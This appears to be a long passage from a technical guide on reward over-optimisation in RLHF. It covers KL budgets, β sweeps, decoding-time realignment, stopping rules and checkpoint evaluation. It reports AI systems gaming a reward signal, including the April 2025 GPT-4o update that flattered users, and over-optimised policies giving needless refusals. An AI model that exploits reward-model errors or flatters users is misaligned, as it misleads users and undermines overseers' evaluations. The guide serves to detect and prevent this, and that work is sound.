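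One difference makes the best-of-n figure too high and the other makes it too low, so no fixed correction factor will work. Even a perfect estimate of the tilted policy's true reward can be wrong for the trained policy, because true reward also depends on how the policy was trained. Ackermann and colleagues show that training k times at the same β, each time using the latest policy as the new reference model, should end at the tilted policy for β/k. In their experiments, this repeated training matched ordinary training at a lower β on proxy reward, but its true reward was significantly higher.

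A team that will deploy best-of-n can use HedgeTune's result directly. For a team that plans to use reinforcement learning, the result is more useful for comparing reward models. If one reward model's best-of-n curve starts to fall at n = 20 and another's is still rising at n = 1,000, the second is probably safer to train against.

### Scaling the KL budget to the preference data

A proxy trained on more comparisons should stay accurate further from the reference model. Aouad and colleagues ask how much further, and propose that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

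√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. Their derivation treats each possible response as having a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability p. There are then two ceilings on the gain.

The KL budget limits how much true reward a policy can gain. Before optimisation, the choice of response is unrelated to its true reward. A standard inequality from information theory then limits the gain of a policy within K nats of the reference model to K/s + sσ²/2 for every positive s. This bound is lowest at s = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A tilted policy reaches this bound if its proxy is perfect and the rewards are normally distributed.

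The data set the other. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns only the average reward. No policy can therefore do better on average than picking the best of the compared candidates. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)), and the exact bound in the paper is

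gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed dataset gets close to this upper bound. Their design compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses at most M comparisons and ranks them all. It then draws a random subset of the candidates among these responses and chooses the highest-ranked member. For large budgets, the gain is about σ√(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M)))), which is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Noisy labels don't change this in the limit, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

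#### What the formula implies for the budget

Beyond about log(pM) nats, extra KL divergence can't raise the ceiling. Doubling the number of comparisons, M, adds about 0.7 nats to this limit, and a tenfold increase adds 2.3. If a team's earlier reward model peaked at 8 nats with 50,000 comparisons, the team might therefore allow 9.4 nats with 200,000 similar ones. For normally distributed scores, the tilted policy has β = σ/√(2 × KL), so the larger KL budget would lower β by only 8%.

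The formula is much less useful for setting a budget from scratch, because p is unknown. With 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 13.3 nats if every response could answer every prompt, but 8.7 nats if one in a hundred could. The construction that nearly reaches the ceiling stops benefiting at half as many nats (6.7 for p = 1), and each doubling of M raises that stopping point by only 0.35 nats.

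The theory also predicts that true reward will level off rather than fall. An upper limit that stops rising is compatible with true reward staying level, and in the construction that approaches the limit, true reward never falls. The proxy there is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so the average proxy reward of any policy built from those comparisons equals its average true reward. Raising the budget can't lower the average proxy reward, so it can't lower the average true reward either. Such a proxy gives an average score to responses it has no information about. A trained network may give some of them very high scores, and true reward falls when the policy moves towards those. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks over-optimisation, but they base this on earlier experiments, not on their theorem.

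#### The experiment

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. The prompts came from a public collection of chatbot questions, about a third of them on coding. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons between responses from a 4-billion-parameter chat model, so M grew from 600 to 300,000 as the number of prompts grew from 2 to 1,000. For each M, they varied the strength of best-of-n or tilting and recorded the highest average gold reward on the 128 held-out prompts. They then fitted each curve to ten of these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains.

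| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it separates √log M from log M much less well. Over this range of M, the two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise if they agree at both ends. The difference in fit was not significant for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, but √log M fitted better for the two larger proxies with exact labels. With noisy labels, where a third of the choices differed from the exact ones, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963. The range of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract covers only the exact labels.

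These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence where it occurs, so they support the budget rule only indirectly. Best-of-n reaches only 8 nats with a pool of 8,192, so it couldn't have tested the rule at the upper end anyway. M grew only by adding new prompts, so the results give little evidence about collecting more comparisons on the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues also left human preferences and policy training to future work. The rule takes no extra work to apply and gives a sensible size for an adjustment, but it can't replace measuring the turning point.

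### Sweeping β on a logarithmic grid

A team eventually has to run training to see what a given β does. Spacing the trial values by a constant factor, as in 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, makes sense because halving β roughly doubles the distance d that the policy moves. If the spacing is a factor of 2 and the range includes the best β, at least one trial value is within a factor of √2 of it. On the reinforcement-learning curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, that value keeps at least 92% of the best gain. Spacing the values by a factor of 4 could lose 39% of that gain.

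The pool estimate helps to choose which values of β to sweep, once β is converted to the units that the training code uses. Each run must continue until its KL divergence levels off, because otherwise the number of steps determines how far the policy moves from the reference model. Even then, a sweep on a smaller model or a shorter schedule can miss a spurious response that the full run will produce.

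#### Decoding-time realignment

Liu and colleagues reduce the number of runs with decoding-time realignment, which imitates a model trained at another β by mixing the outputs of the reference model and one trained model. For the tilted policy at β, the ratio π(y)/ref(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), so raising it to the power k gives the tilt for β/k:

policy at β/k ∝ ref(y) × (π(y)/ref(y))^k = ref(y)^(1−k) × π(y)^k

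The reward itself is no longer needed. Normalising over all possible responses is still infeasible, so Liu and colleagues apply the rule to one token at a time. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and exponentiating and normalising the logits gives the probabilities. Multiplying powers of probabilities amounts to adding multiples of logits, so the mixed model uses

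k × trained logits + (1 − k) × reference logits

Setting k = 1 gives the trained model, and k = 0 gives the reference model. Setting k = 0.5 approximates training with twice the original β, and k = 2 approximates training with half of it.

Working token by token introduces an error, because an opening's probability should depend on all the responses that can follow it. Suppose the reference model starts half its responses with A and half with B. For every response starting with A, exp(r/β) is 2. Of the responses starting with B, 90% have an exp(r/β) of 1 and 10% have an exp(r/β) of 11, though these high scores may well be spurious. The table shows how often the policy gives one of these rare, high-scoring responses.

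| k | Imitated coefficient | Exact tilted policy | Token-by-token mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2β | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| 1 | β | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 | β/2 | 71% | 47% |

The mix is a close approximation when k is below 1, but when k is above 1 it badly underestimates the share of the rare response, because A and B are equally likely in the trained model and so stay equally likely in the mix. Training at a low β and imitating higher ones is therefore better than the reverse.

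#### How well it matched retrained models

Liu and colleagues first rewarded a small summarisation model only for writing summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. The mixed models earned similar rewards to models retrained at the corresponding β and wrote summaries of similar length. For both mixed and retrained models, summary quality, as rated by a language model, fell as the length reward rose. Mixing therefore reproduced over-optimisation as well as the improvement in proxy reward.

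On Reddit summaries with a learned reward model, they trained at β = 0.1 and imitated values from 0.2 down to 0.01. Google's PaLM 2 judged which summaries were better for 1,000 posts. Win rates of the mixed and retrained models generally agreed, even for k above 1. Results from the mixed models suggested that β = 0.1 was too high, and retraining at lower values confirmed it. The mixed and retrained models increasingly diverged for k above 1 on another measure, how often a model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred.

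A third task was to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. At very small k, the model invented content. At k = 2 it invented less, and at k = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and started to produce stray characters. Copying is the expected result of over-optimising a reward for adding nothing. The stray characters may only be a side effect of extrapolating the logits, so they are poor evidence of what training at β/5 would produce.

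Liu and colleagues also used the method to choose a larger β for the chat model Zephyr. The model's score on a set of general questions was close to its maximum at the original β = 0.1 and hardly lower when they used the method to imitate β = 0.2. They then retrained the model at 0.2, and it scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original. The retrained model kept more of its skill at mathematics and had a higher average score on a wider set of benchmarks.

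Mixing runs two models for every token, which doubles the time and memory needed to generate text but still takes much less compute than a training run. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this overhead but performed worse. Neither method can show what a model would have learned at a lower β. If the trained model never sampled a particular spurious response, its logits contain little trace of that response's high reward, and no value of k will make the response likely.

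#### The extension to image models

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. Each step draws from a normal distribution. Mixing the reference and trained models' distributions by the same rule gives another normal distribution, and if the two variances are equal, its mean is k × the trained mean + (1 − k) × the reference mean. If the variances differ and k is above 1, the rule can fail because the new variance may be negative.

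They trained the image model SDXL at six values of β, which took about 336 GPU-hours each, and compared the results with imitations on 500 prompts. The table gives average scores from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer, with the model trained at β = 2,000 as the basis for imitation. (These coefficients are on a different scale from those for language models.)

| β | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
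| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 0.2273 | 0.2314 | 0.2313 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.2308 |
| Imitated | 0.2243 | 0.2296 | 0.2313 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | 0.2305 |

The imitation is good enough to rule out a bad region of β, but it can't rank the good values. Manujith and colleagues emphasise that the errors are tiny relative to the scores, averaging 0.15% across all the imitations with k of at most 1, but the scores barely change with β. When β is above 2,000, the errors of 0.0001 to 0.0003 are about as large as the differences between neighbouring coefficients. The imitation correctly shows a sharp drop at 500, but it also shows one at 1,000, where the retrained model had the highest score of all.

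Imitating a higher coefficient also worked when the starting model was over-optimised. Manujith and colleagues started from the model trained at β = 500 and, using k = 0.25, largely recovered the style and detail of images from the model trained at β = 2,000.

### Choosing from noisy results

Suppose a team has run the five-value sweep, and people have compared each policy's responses with the reference model's on 600 prompts. These results are invented:

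| β | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Win rate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.3 | 58% | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 2.4 | 66% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 3.6 | 68% | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 34 | 4.9 | 65% | 1.9 |
| 0.025 | 75 | 6.3 | 54% | 2.0 |

β = 0.1 has the highest win rate, but its lead over 0.2 is 2 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points if the judgments are independent. The judgments can't separate 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. They do show that 0.4 is too high and 0.025 too low, since both are at least 7 points behind each of the middle three.

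A sensible rule is to take the largest β whose win rate is within one standard error of the best, using the standard error of the difference. Here that is 0.2. It gives up perhaps 2 points of win rate but keeps the KL divergence at 6 nats instead of 15, so the reward model is less likely to have to score unfamiliar responses. Overshooting also usually does more harm than stopping short, which is another reason to prefer the larger value.

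Decoding-time realignment can then test values in between. Starting from the β = 0.1 run, setting k = 0.5 approximates β = 0.2, and the team can compare this approximation with the model it trained at that value. Suppose the approximation wins 65% of the time, close to the trained model's 66%. The team then tries k = 0.67, which approximates β = 0.15, and gets 69%. The difference from the results at neighbouring values is still within the noise, so it doesn't justify another training run. Detecting a 2-point lead would require reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point, which would take about 4,400 judgments per policy.

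The table's error bars cover only the choice of prompts and the judges' noise. If runs with the same β but different random seeds typically differ from their average by 2 points, the real standard error of each win rate is about 2.8. Repeating the runs at 0.2 and 0.1 would be a better use of compute than adding a sixth value of β. If the team chooses the policy with the highest win rate, it should measure that policy again on new prompts. Among three equally good policies, the one with the highest measured win rate will look about 1.6 points better than it is, purely because of noise.

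## Detecting the turning point during training

A sweep can miss spurious responses that the full run will produce, so a team still has to watch for the turning point during the run. Neither proxy reward nor KL divergence will show it. The measurement closest to true reward is to have people or a strong language model compare the policy's responses with the reference model's. A second reward model not used in training is less direct. Response length, diversity and the KL curve are even less direct, and are mostly useful for deciding when to run a better check.

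### Comparing checkpoints with the reference model

The team saves checkpoints at regular intervals and collects answers to the same held-out prompts from each checkpoint and from the reference model. Judges see both answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the better one or call a tie. The checkpoint's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

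Near 50%, the standard error of a win rate over n independent comparisons is √(0.25/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. A margin of ±2 points therefore takes

0.25 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400 comparisons

A margin of ±5 points takes 384 comparisons, and ±1 point takes about 9,600. Ties add no noise, so if 30% of the comparisons are ties, about 1,700 in total are enough for ±2 points.

Inconsistent judges make differences look smaller. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is what we would expect if each independently picked the better response 84% of the time. Such judges would shrink a 3-point difference to 2 points, so detecting it would take more than twice as many comparisons.

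The win rate against the reference model shows whether training has helped so far, but finding the peak requires comparing checkpoints with each other. Suppose an earlier checkpoint beats the reference model 68% of the time and a later one 65%. Telling them apart by these win rates takes about 1,900 comparisons for each checkpoint. If the Bradley–Terry model holds for the policies, the later checkpoint would beat the earlier one 46.6% of the time, and about 850 direct comparisons would be enough to detect the decline. Once the win rate stops rising, it makes sense to compare each new checkpoint directly with the best one so far.

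Even with exact measurements, a team could identify a peak only after later scores had fallen below it. The curve is also flat near the top, so the early decline is small. Suppose that the win rate climbs from 50% to 68% in proportion to true reward, following the reinforcement-learning curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. By the time the win rate has fallen 2 points from its peak, the distance d is 1.5 times its best value. An unpenalised run that peaked at step 1,000 would reach that distance at about step 1,500. The delay wastes compute, but the team loses no quality if it still has the checkpoint from step 1,000. If it saves checkpoints more often than it evaluates them, it can go back and test those around the apparent peak.

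A strong language model can judge thousands of pairs of responses for much less money than human judges. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to compare policies with the supervised model throughout training. The study trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders to offset any preference for one position. With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, win rates fell markedly late in training. A KL penalty reduced the decline but also limited the improvement.

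The judge may have the same biases as the reward model. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes how preference training reliably raised scores on chat benchmarks with language-model judges, without a proportional gain in ordinary use or in Chatbot Arena, where users vote. Two such benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for response length. A few hundred human judgments will show roughly how well the judge agrees with people. Some of them should cover responses from late checkpoints, which are the least like those people have already compared.

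A pooled win rate can also stay level while one kind of prompt improves and another gets worse. The reward model that Miao and colleagues propose removed the late decline on helpfulness prompts, but some of it remained on harmlessness prompts. A team that wants to measure the win rate to within ±2 percentage points for each kind of prompt needs about 2,400 comparisons per kind.

### Stopping after two declines

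A team also needs a rule for deciding when a lower score is a real decline. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping a run after two consecutive declines in its evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. They designed the rule for shared computing clusters, where stopping one job frees its processors for others. They report that the rule stopped 99.3% of over-optimised jobs and 1.5% of jobs that were not over-optimised, and that 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were over-optimised.

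These figures come entirely from simulated jobs. The simulator generated each job's scores from a formula and trained no language models. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, it rose until the end, apart from noise. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a replay of the rule on real training records.

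Real runs are likely to be harder to classify, because a run with a well-chosen β levels off instead of rising to the end. On a plateau, the scores differ only by noise, and any three in a row have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order. Over six evaluations, the rule would stop such a run 52% of the time. Stopping then does little harm, since the run is no longer improving, but it isn't evidence of over-optimisation.

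The 1.5% is a share of all healthy jobs, including kinds of fine-tuning other than RLHF. A rule that stops every RLHF job wrongly stops 64.5% of these healthy jobs, so that is the share that are RLHF jobs. If all the jobs counted in the 1.5% were RLHF jobs, the rate among healthy RLHF jobs would be about 2.3%.

Noise in the scores affects the results considerably:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Recall | Healthy jobs stopped |
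| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

If the score is a win rate between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to 100 comparisons per checkpoint, and 0.01 to about 2,500. The simulated drops of 0.10 or more are much larger than the 2 or 3 points a team would want to catch, so a real evaluation needs less noise than the table suggests.

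The rule's delay depends on how often the team evaluates. If a run peaks 65% of the way through and the team evaluates every 15% of the run, the second decline appears at 90%. In the simulation, evaluating every 5% saved 24% of the planned compute, every 15% saved 10%, and every 30% saved less than 1%. Waiting for four declines at 15% intervals stopped only two of the 200 runs, because the others ended before a fourth decline appeared.

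### A second reward model

A second reward model can score every batch of responses, including those generated between evaluations. Bai and colleagues used such a model in their experiment with split comparison data. According to Lambert, it had 52 billion parameters, the same number as the model used in training.

To repeat this, a team can shift and scale each reward model's scores so that the reference model's responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then plot the policy's average scores during training. A widening gap between the two averages suggests that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the reward model it trains against. As with proxy and true reward, the gap can open well before the turning point, so the sign to look for is a fall in the held-out score.

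This works only for errors that the two models don't share. In the example with three kinds of response, suppose the held-out model and the proxy both score ordinary responses 0 and good ones 2. The proxy scores spurious responses 4, although their true reward is −2. The next table shows what happens for different held-out scores of the spurious responses.

| Held-out score of a spurious response | β where the held-out score peaks | True reward at that β |
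| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 (none of the proxy's error) | 0.704 | 0.97 |
| 0 (a third of it) | 0.588 | 0.87 |
| 1 (half of it) | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| 2 or more (two-thirds or more) | No peak | Falls towards −2 |

If the held-out model has half of the proxy's error, the warning comes after true reward has lost over 40% of its peak value, and if the held-out model has two-thirds of the error, there is no warning.

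Two reward models trained on random halves of one dataset are likely to share errors. Both halves come from the same labellers judging the same kinds of response, and both models usually start from the same language model. If the labellers favour long or flattering answers, both models learn to favour them. A held-out model is more likely to reveal such errors if it starts from a different language model and is trained on judgements from different labellers.

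Holding out comparisons also leaves fewer for the reward model used in training. The held-out model needs well over 2,000 comparisons, because Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about that many. A fall in the held-out model's score is a good reason to pause the run and compare checkpoints, though a continued rise is only weak reassurance.

### Indirect warning signs

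Training several reward models with different random seeds gives a related signal. If their scores vary much more on the policy's responses than on the reference model's, the policy has probably moved to text for which the comparisons leave the score uncertain. Unfamiliar responses can also be good, so this disagreement can be a false alarm. The models can also agree because they share a mistake. (Ensembles can also supply the training reward.)

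Response length is easy to track, and people's preference for long answers makes it one of the most common targets of over-optimisation. Miao and colleagues found that policies trained with an ordinary reward model gave much longer answers than policies trained with their own reward model. But longer answers can be better, and Lambert cites Starling Beta, a chat model that gained ten places in Chatbot Arena, as a case where the extra length helped raters. Tracking length can also miss a failure, because an over-cautious policy may give short refusals.

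A rough calculation shows how much of a reward gain could come from length. Suppose that among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, proxy reward tends to rise by 0.3 points for each additional 100 tokens. If the policy's responses are 200 tokens longer and score 1.0 point higher, length could account for 0.6 points of the gain. Comparing responses of similar length would show whether the rest is a real improvement.

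Loss of diversity is a weaker sign, since optimisation makes responses more alike even when the reward is perfect. It can also come too late. In the three-response example, the entropy of the tilted policy, a measure of how varied its responses are, rises from 0.33 nats in the reference model to 0.91 nats at the turning point. At β = 0.5 it is still 0.91 nats, although true reward has almost halved. Similarity between answers to unrelated prompts is more informative, because a phrase that the reward model overvalues tends to spread across prompts. Bai and colleagues' policy recommended therapy in this way, and Lambert lists stock openings such as "Certainly!" among the habits of early over-optimised chat models. Counting phrases that have become much more common than in the reference model's answers would detect both habits.

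The KL divergence should level off when β is fixed and the run is long enough. Renewed growth can mean that the policy has found a new way to earn reward. This growth is easier to see on a plot of the square root of the KL divergence against training steps, where an unpenalised run follows roughly a straight line. Longer responses or a higher learning rate can also cause this growth, and a few rare tokens can make a k3 estimate jump. The team should therefore check the summed k1 estimate and the response length first, then read the responses with the largest log-ratios. A steady KL curve is only weak evidence that behaviour hasn't changed much, since a small change in the policy can have a large effect on behaviour.

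### Outliers in the reward model's representation

Miao and colleagues' reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Its training favours vectors that predict people's choices and penalises vectors that carry other information about the response, which should remove features that don't matter to people. The vectors of over-optimised responses lay far from those of the supervised model's responses, and Miao and colleagues turned this into a detection index:

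1. Compute the vectors of the supervised model's responses, then their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each of the policy's responses, with vector s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). For a single number, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. For a vector, it also accounts for correlations between the numbers.
3. Flag the response if a supervised response would have less than a 1% chance of being that far away. If the supervised vectors follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which supplies the cutoff. With 128 numbers, the average squared distance is 128 and the cutoff is about 168.
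4. Report the share of responses flagged. Miao and colleagues call this the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

In theory the index starts at 1%, but it can start higher because Miao and colleagues remove the supervised model's most extreme responses to make the remaining vectors closer to normal. A team should therefore measure the starting value on fresh responses from the supervised model.

When training used an ordinary reward model, the index stayed low early on and rose sharply later, as the win rates fell. This happened for all four language models, and tests on 15 datasets with Llama 2 7B gave similar results. The index works only with InfoRM's vectors, because outliers in an ordinary reward model didn't reliably correspond to over-optimised responses. A team can train with an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor, but this requires training a second model.

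GPT-4 labelled responses as over-optimised using three criteria: severe repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. The results therefore provide little evidence about subtler faults, such as flattery or confident errors. A policy that learns to write unusually good answers might also produce outliers, although Miao and colleagues found that normal responses stayed close to the supervised model's.

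They also used the index to stop training early. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained to the end and to one trained with a tuned KL coefficient. The appendix describing this test gives no stopping threshold, so another team would have to choose its own. The test covered only Llama 2 7B on two sets of mostly helpfulness prompts. In the paper's main results for that model, the KL penalty helped most on harmlessness and safety prompts, which this test largely left out.

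In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a new reward model to tell a model's responses before RLHF from its responses after, then split the new reward model's score into separate features. They use a small set of known over-optimised responses to find which features contribute unusually heavily to those responses' scores. They report that these features rank a random over-optimised response above a random normal one 86% to 91% of the time, against 58% to 79% for the proxy reward. Guessing would give 50%, so a high proxy reward alone can be a poor sign of over-optimisation. The method could compare any checkpoint with the reference model, but it may miss new kinds of failure because it starts from known examples.

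### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule that provably stops training before true reward falls. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so each reward function has a direction of change in the frequencies that raises reward fastest. The rule depends on the angle between the directions for the proxy and true rewards. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

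Suppose this angle is at most θ, and a training step moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. Per unit of distance, proxy reward rises at cos φ times its steepest possible rate. The angle between the step and the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ, so true reward is certain to rise only if φ + θ is less than 90°. This is the same as requiring cos φ to exceed sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

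gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible gain per unit distance

With θ = 30°, training stops when the gain per unit distance falls below half of the steepest rate. With θ = 60°, it stops below 87%. Steps become less efficient during training because frequencies can't fall below zero. Once the policy has stopped taking an action altogether, it has to turn away from the proxy's direction, and true reward may then fall. (The inequality in the paper's pseudocode is the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the theorem.)

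The guarantee requires θ to be an upper bound on the actual angle. If the actual angle is larger than θ, true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. If the gain per unit distance doesn't decline steadily, the rule still prevents a fall but may not stop at the best point.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller for smaller angles. In about four-fifths of the experiments, true reward would not have fallen without the rule, so any reward lost there brought no benefit.

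For a language model, each possible opening of a response is a separate state, so a team could estimate the distance moved only by sampling. Finding θ is harder. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgments, but judging the reference model's usual responses can make θ look much too small. In the three-response example, the correlation of 0.95 on those responses gives an angle of 18°. Treating each kind of response as a single action and counting all three equally, as the rule does, gives 120°, and above 90° no step is guaranteed to raise true reward.

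Stopping when the gain in proxy reward per nat falls below a threshold amounts to setting a minimum β, because β equals that gain at the optimum. Without a credible bound on θ, a team would still have to find the threshold by evaluating checkpoints.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, and the model praised the user for claiming "identity as God". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

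OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

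The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later account discusses reward signals and testing but not the KL coefficient, so the case doesn't show that a larger β would have prevented the problem.

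The user trial and the thumbs ratings both measured whether people liked a response at the time, so both could favour flattery. Human comparisons can share this weakness, just as a held-out reward model can share the proxy's errors. If the judges prefer what the reward model rewards, the win rate can keep rising as the responses get worse. Asking some judges about specific faults, such as whether the answer agrees with a false claim, gives evidence that may not show up in overall preferences.

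Reading responses can also reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure. If the fault affects 3% of responses, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The highest-scoring responses at each checkpoint are also worth reading, because undeserved scores should be most common among them. After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the only evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good.

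### Acting on the signals

In the table below, a change in win rate means one larger than its 95% margin.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate and held-out score both rise | The run is probably short of the turning point | Continue, and keep reading samples |
| Win rate is level while proxy reward and KL divergence rise | The run is near the flat top of the curve | Compare directly with the best earlier checkpoint, and stop if there is no gain |
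| Win rate falls, or the new checkpoint loses to an earlier one | The run has passed the turning point | Stop and return to the best checkpoint; use a larger β for any further training |
| Held-out score falls but win rate doesn't | The policy may be exploiting its own reward model's errors | Pause, run a larger comparison and read the highest-scoring responses |
| Win rate rises on some prompts and falls on others | One β doesn't suit all the prompts | Change the mix of prompts, or set β separately for each kind |
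| Length, repeated phrases or outliers increase but win rate doesn't fall | The change may be harmless, or the judge may share the reward model's bias | Have people compare answers of similar length |
| KL divergence jumps and nothing else changes | The cause may be estimator noise, longer responses or a new behaviour | Check summed k1 and length, then read the responses with the largest log-ratios |
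| All measurements look good but readers are uneasy | There may be a fault that no evaluation covers | Hold the release and write a test for the suspected fault |

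## Holding the model at the chosen distance

After choosing β or a KL budget, a team still has to keep the model at the intended distance from the reference model. At the exact optimum the two choices are equivalent, because each β corresponds to one KL divergence. In a real run the same β can lead to quite different divergences, so it matters whether the team fixes β, adjusts it to hit a KL target or stops the run at a KL limit. The team can also change β on a schedule or replace the reference model partway through.

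### A fixed coefficient

A constant β needs no extra code, but its value matters a lot. An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* compares labellers' ratings of policies trained with different values of β. The ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

The distance a given β produces depends on how much the proxy rewards vary. If they are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tilted policy is σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference model. At β = 0.5, the distance is 0.5 nats for a prompt with σ = 0.5 and 8 nats for one with σ = 2. Doubling every score quadruples both distances. Some of this variation between prompts is useful, since the policy moves furthest where the scores differ most, but it does harm when the scores differ because the reward model is wrong.

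Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained at the same β with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. They built a controller to keep the KL divergence close to a chosen value.

### A controller with a KL target

The controller of Ziegler and colleagues updates β in three steps:

1. Measure the policy's KL divergence, subtract the target and divide by the target. This gives the relative error.
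2. Clip the error to between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1 × the clipped error. The factor 0.1 is the gain.

Suppose the target KL divergence is 6 nats and the measured value is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. The clip gives the same 2% increase for any measured value of 7.2 nats or more. If the KL divergence stays that high, β doubles after about 35 updates and grows tenfold after about 116.

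That is slow, but the runs were long. Two million responses in batches of 1,024 make about 1,950 batches, and the summarisation runs had twice as many because they used batches of 512.

#### Lag and overshoot

β depends on the whole history of errors, and this causes trouble at the start. The policy begins at zero nats, far below the target, so β falls by 2% per update. If the policy takes 100 updates to reach 6 nats, β has fallen to 13% of its initial value by then. Even if the initial value was exactly right for 6 nats, the policy now overshoots, and β needs about another 100 updates to recover.

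The controller can also oscillate near the target. In a simple model, halving β eventually quadruples the KL divergence, but the policy closes only 2% of the remaining gap (on a log scale) at each update. For errors too small to be clipped, a gain of 0.1 then makes the KL divergence swing above and below the target with a period of about 100 updates, each swing about 60% as large as the one before. With a gain of 0.01, each swing is only 16% as large as the one before, but doubling β takes almost 350 updates. A better initial β doesn't remove this trade-off, but starting the controller only once the policy is near the target helps.

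In one PPO run in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), an adaptive controller may have raised the KL penalty too late and then too far. The run started with a β of 0.05, and its reward began to drop partway through. The paper attributes the drop to the policy having moved so far that the KL term came to dominate the reward. A run without KL control reached a higher reward at a much higher KL divergence. The drop isn't over-optimisation, because the reward here is the proxy's own score.

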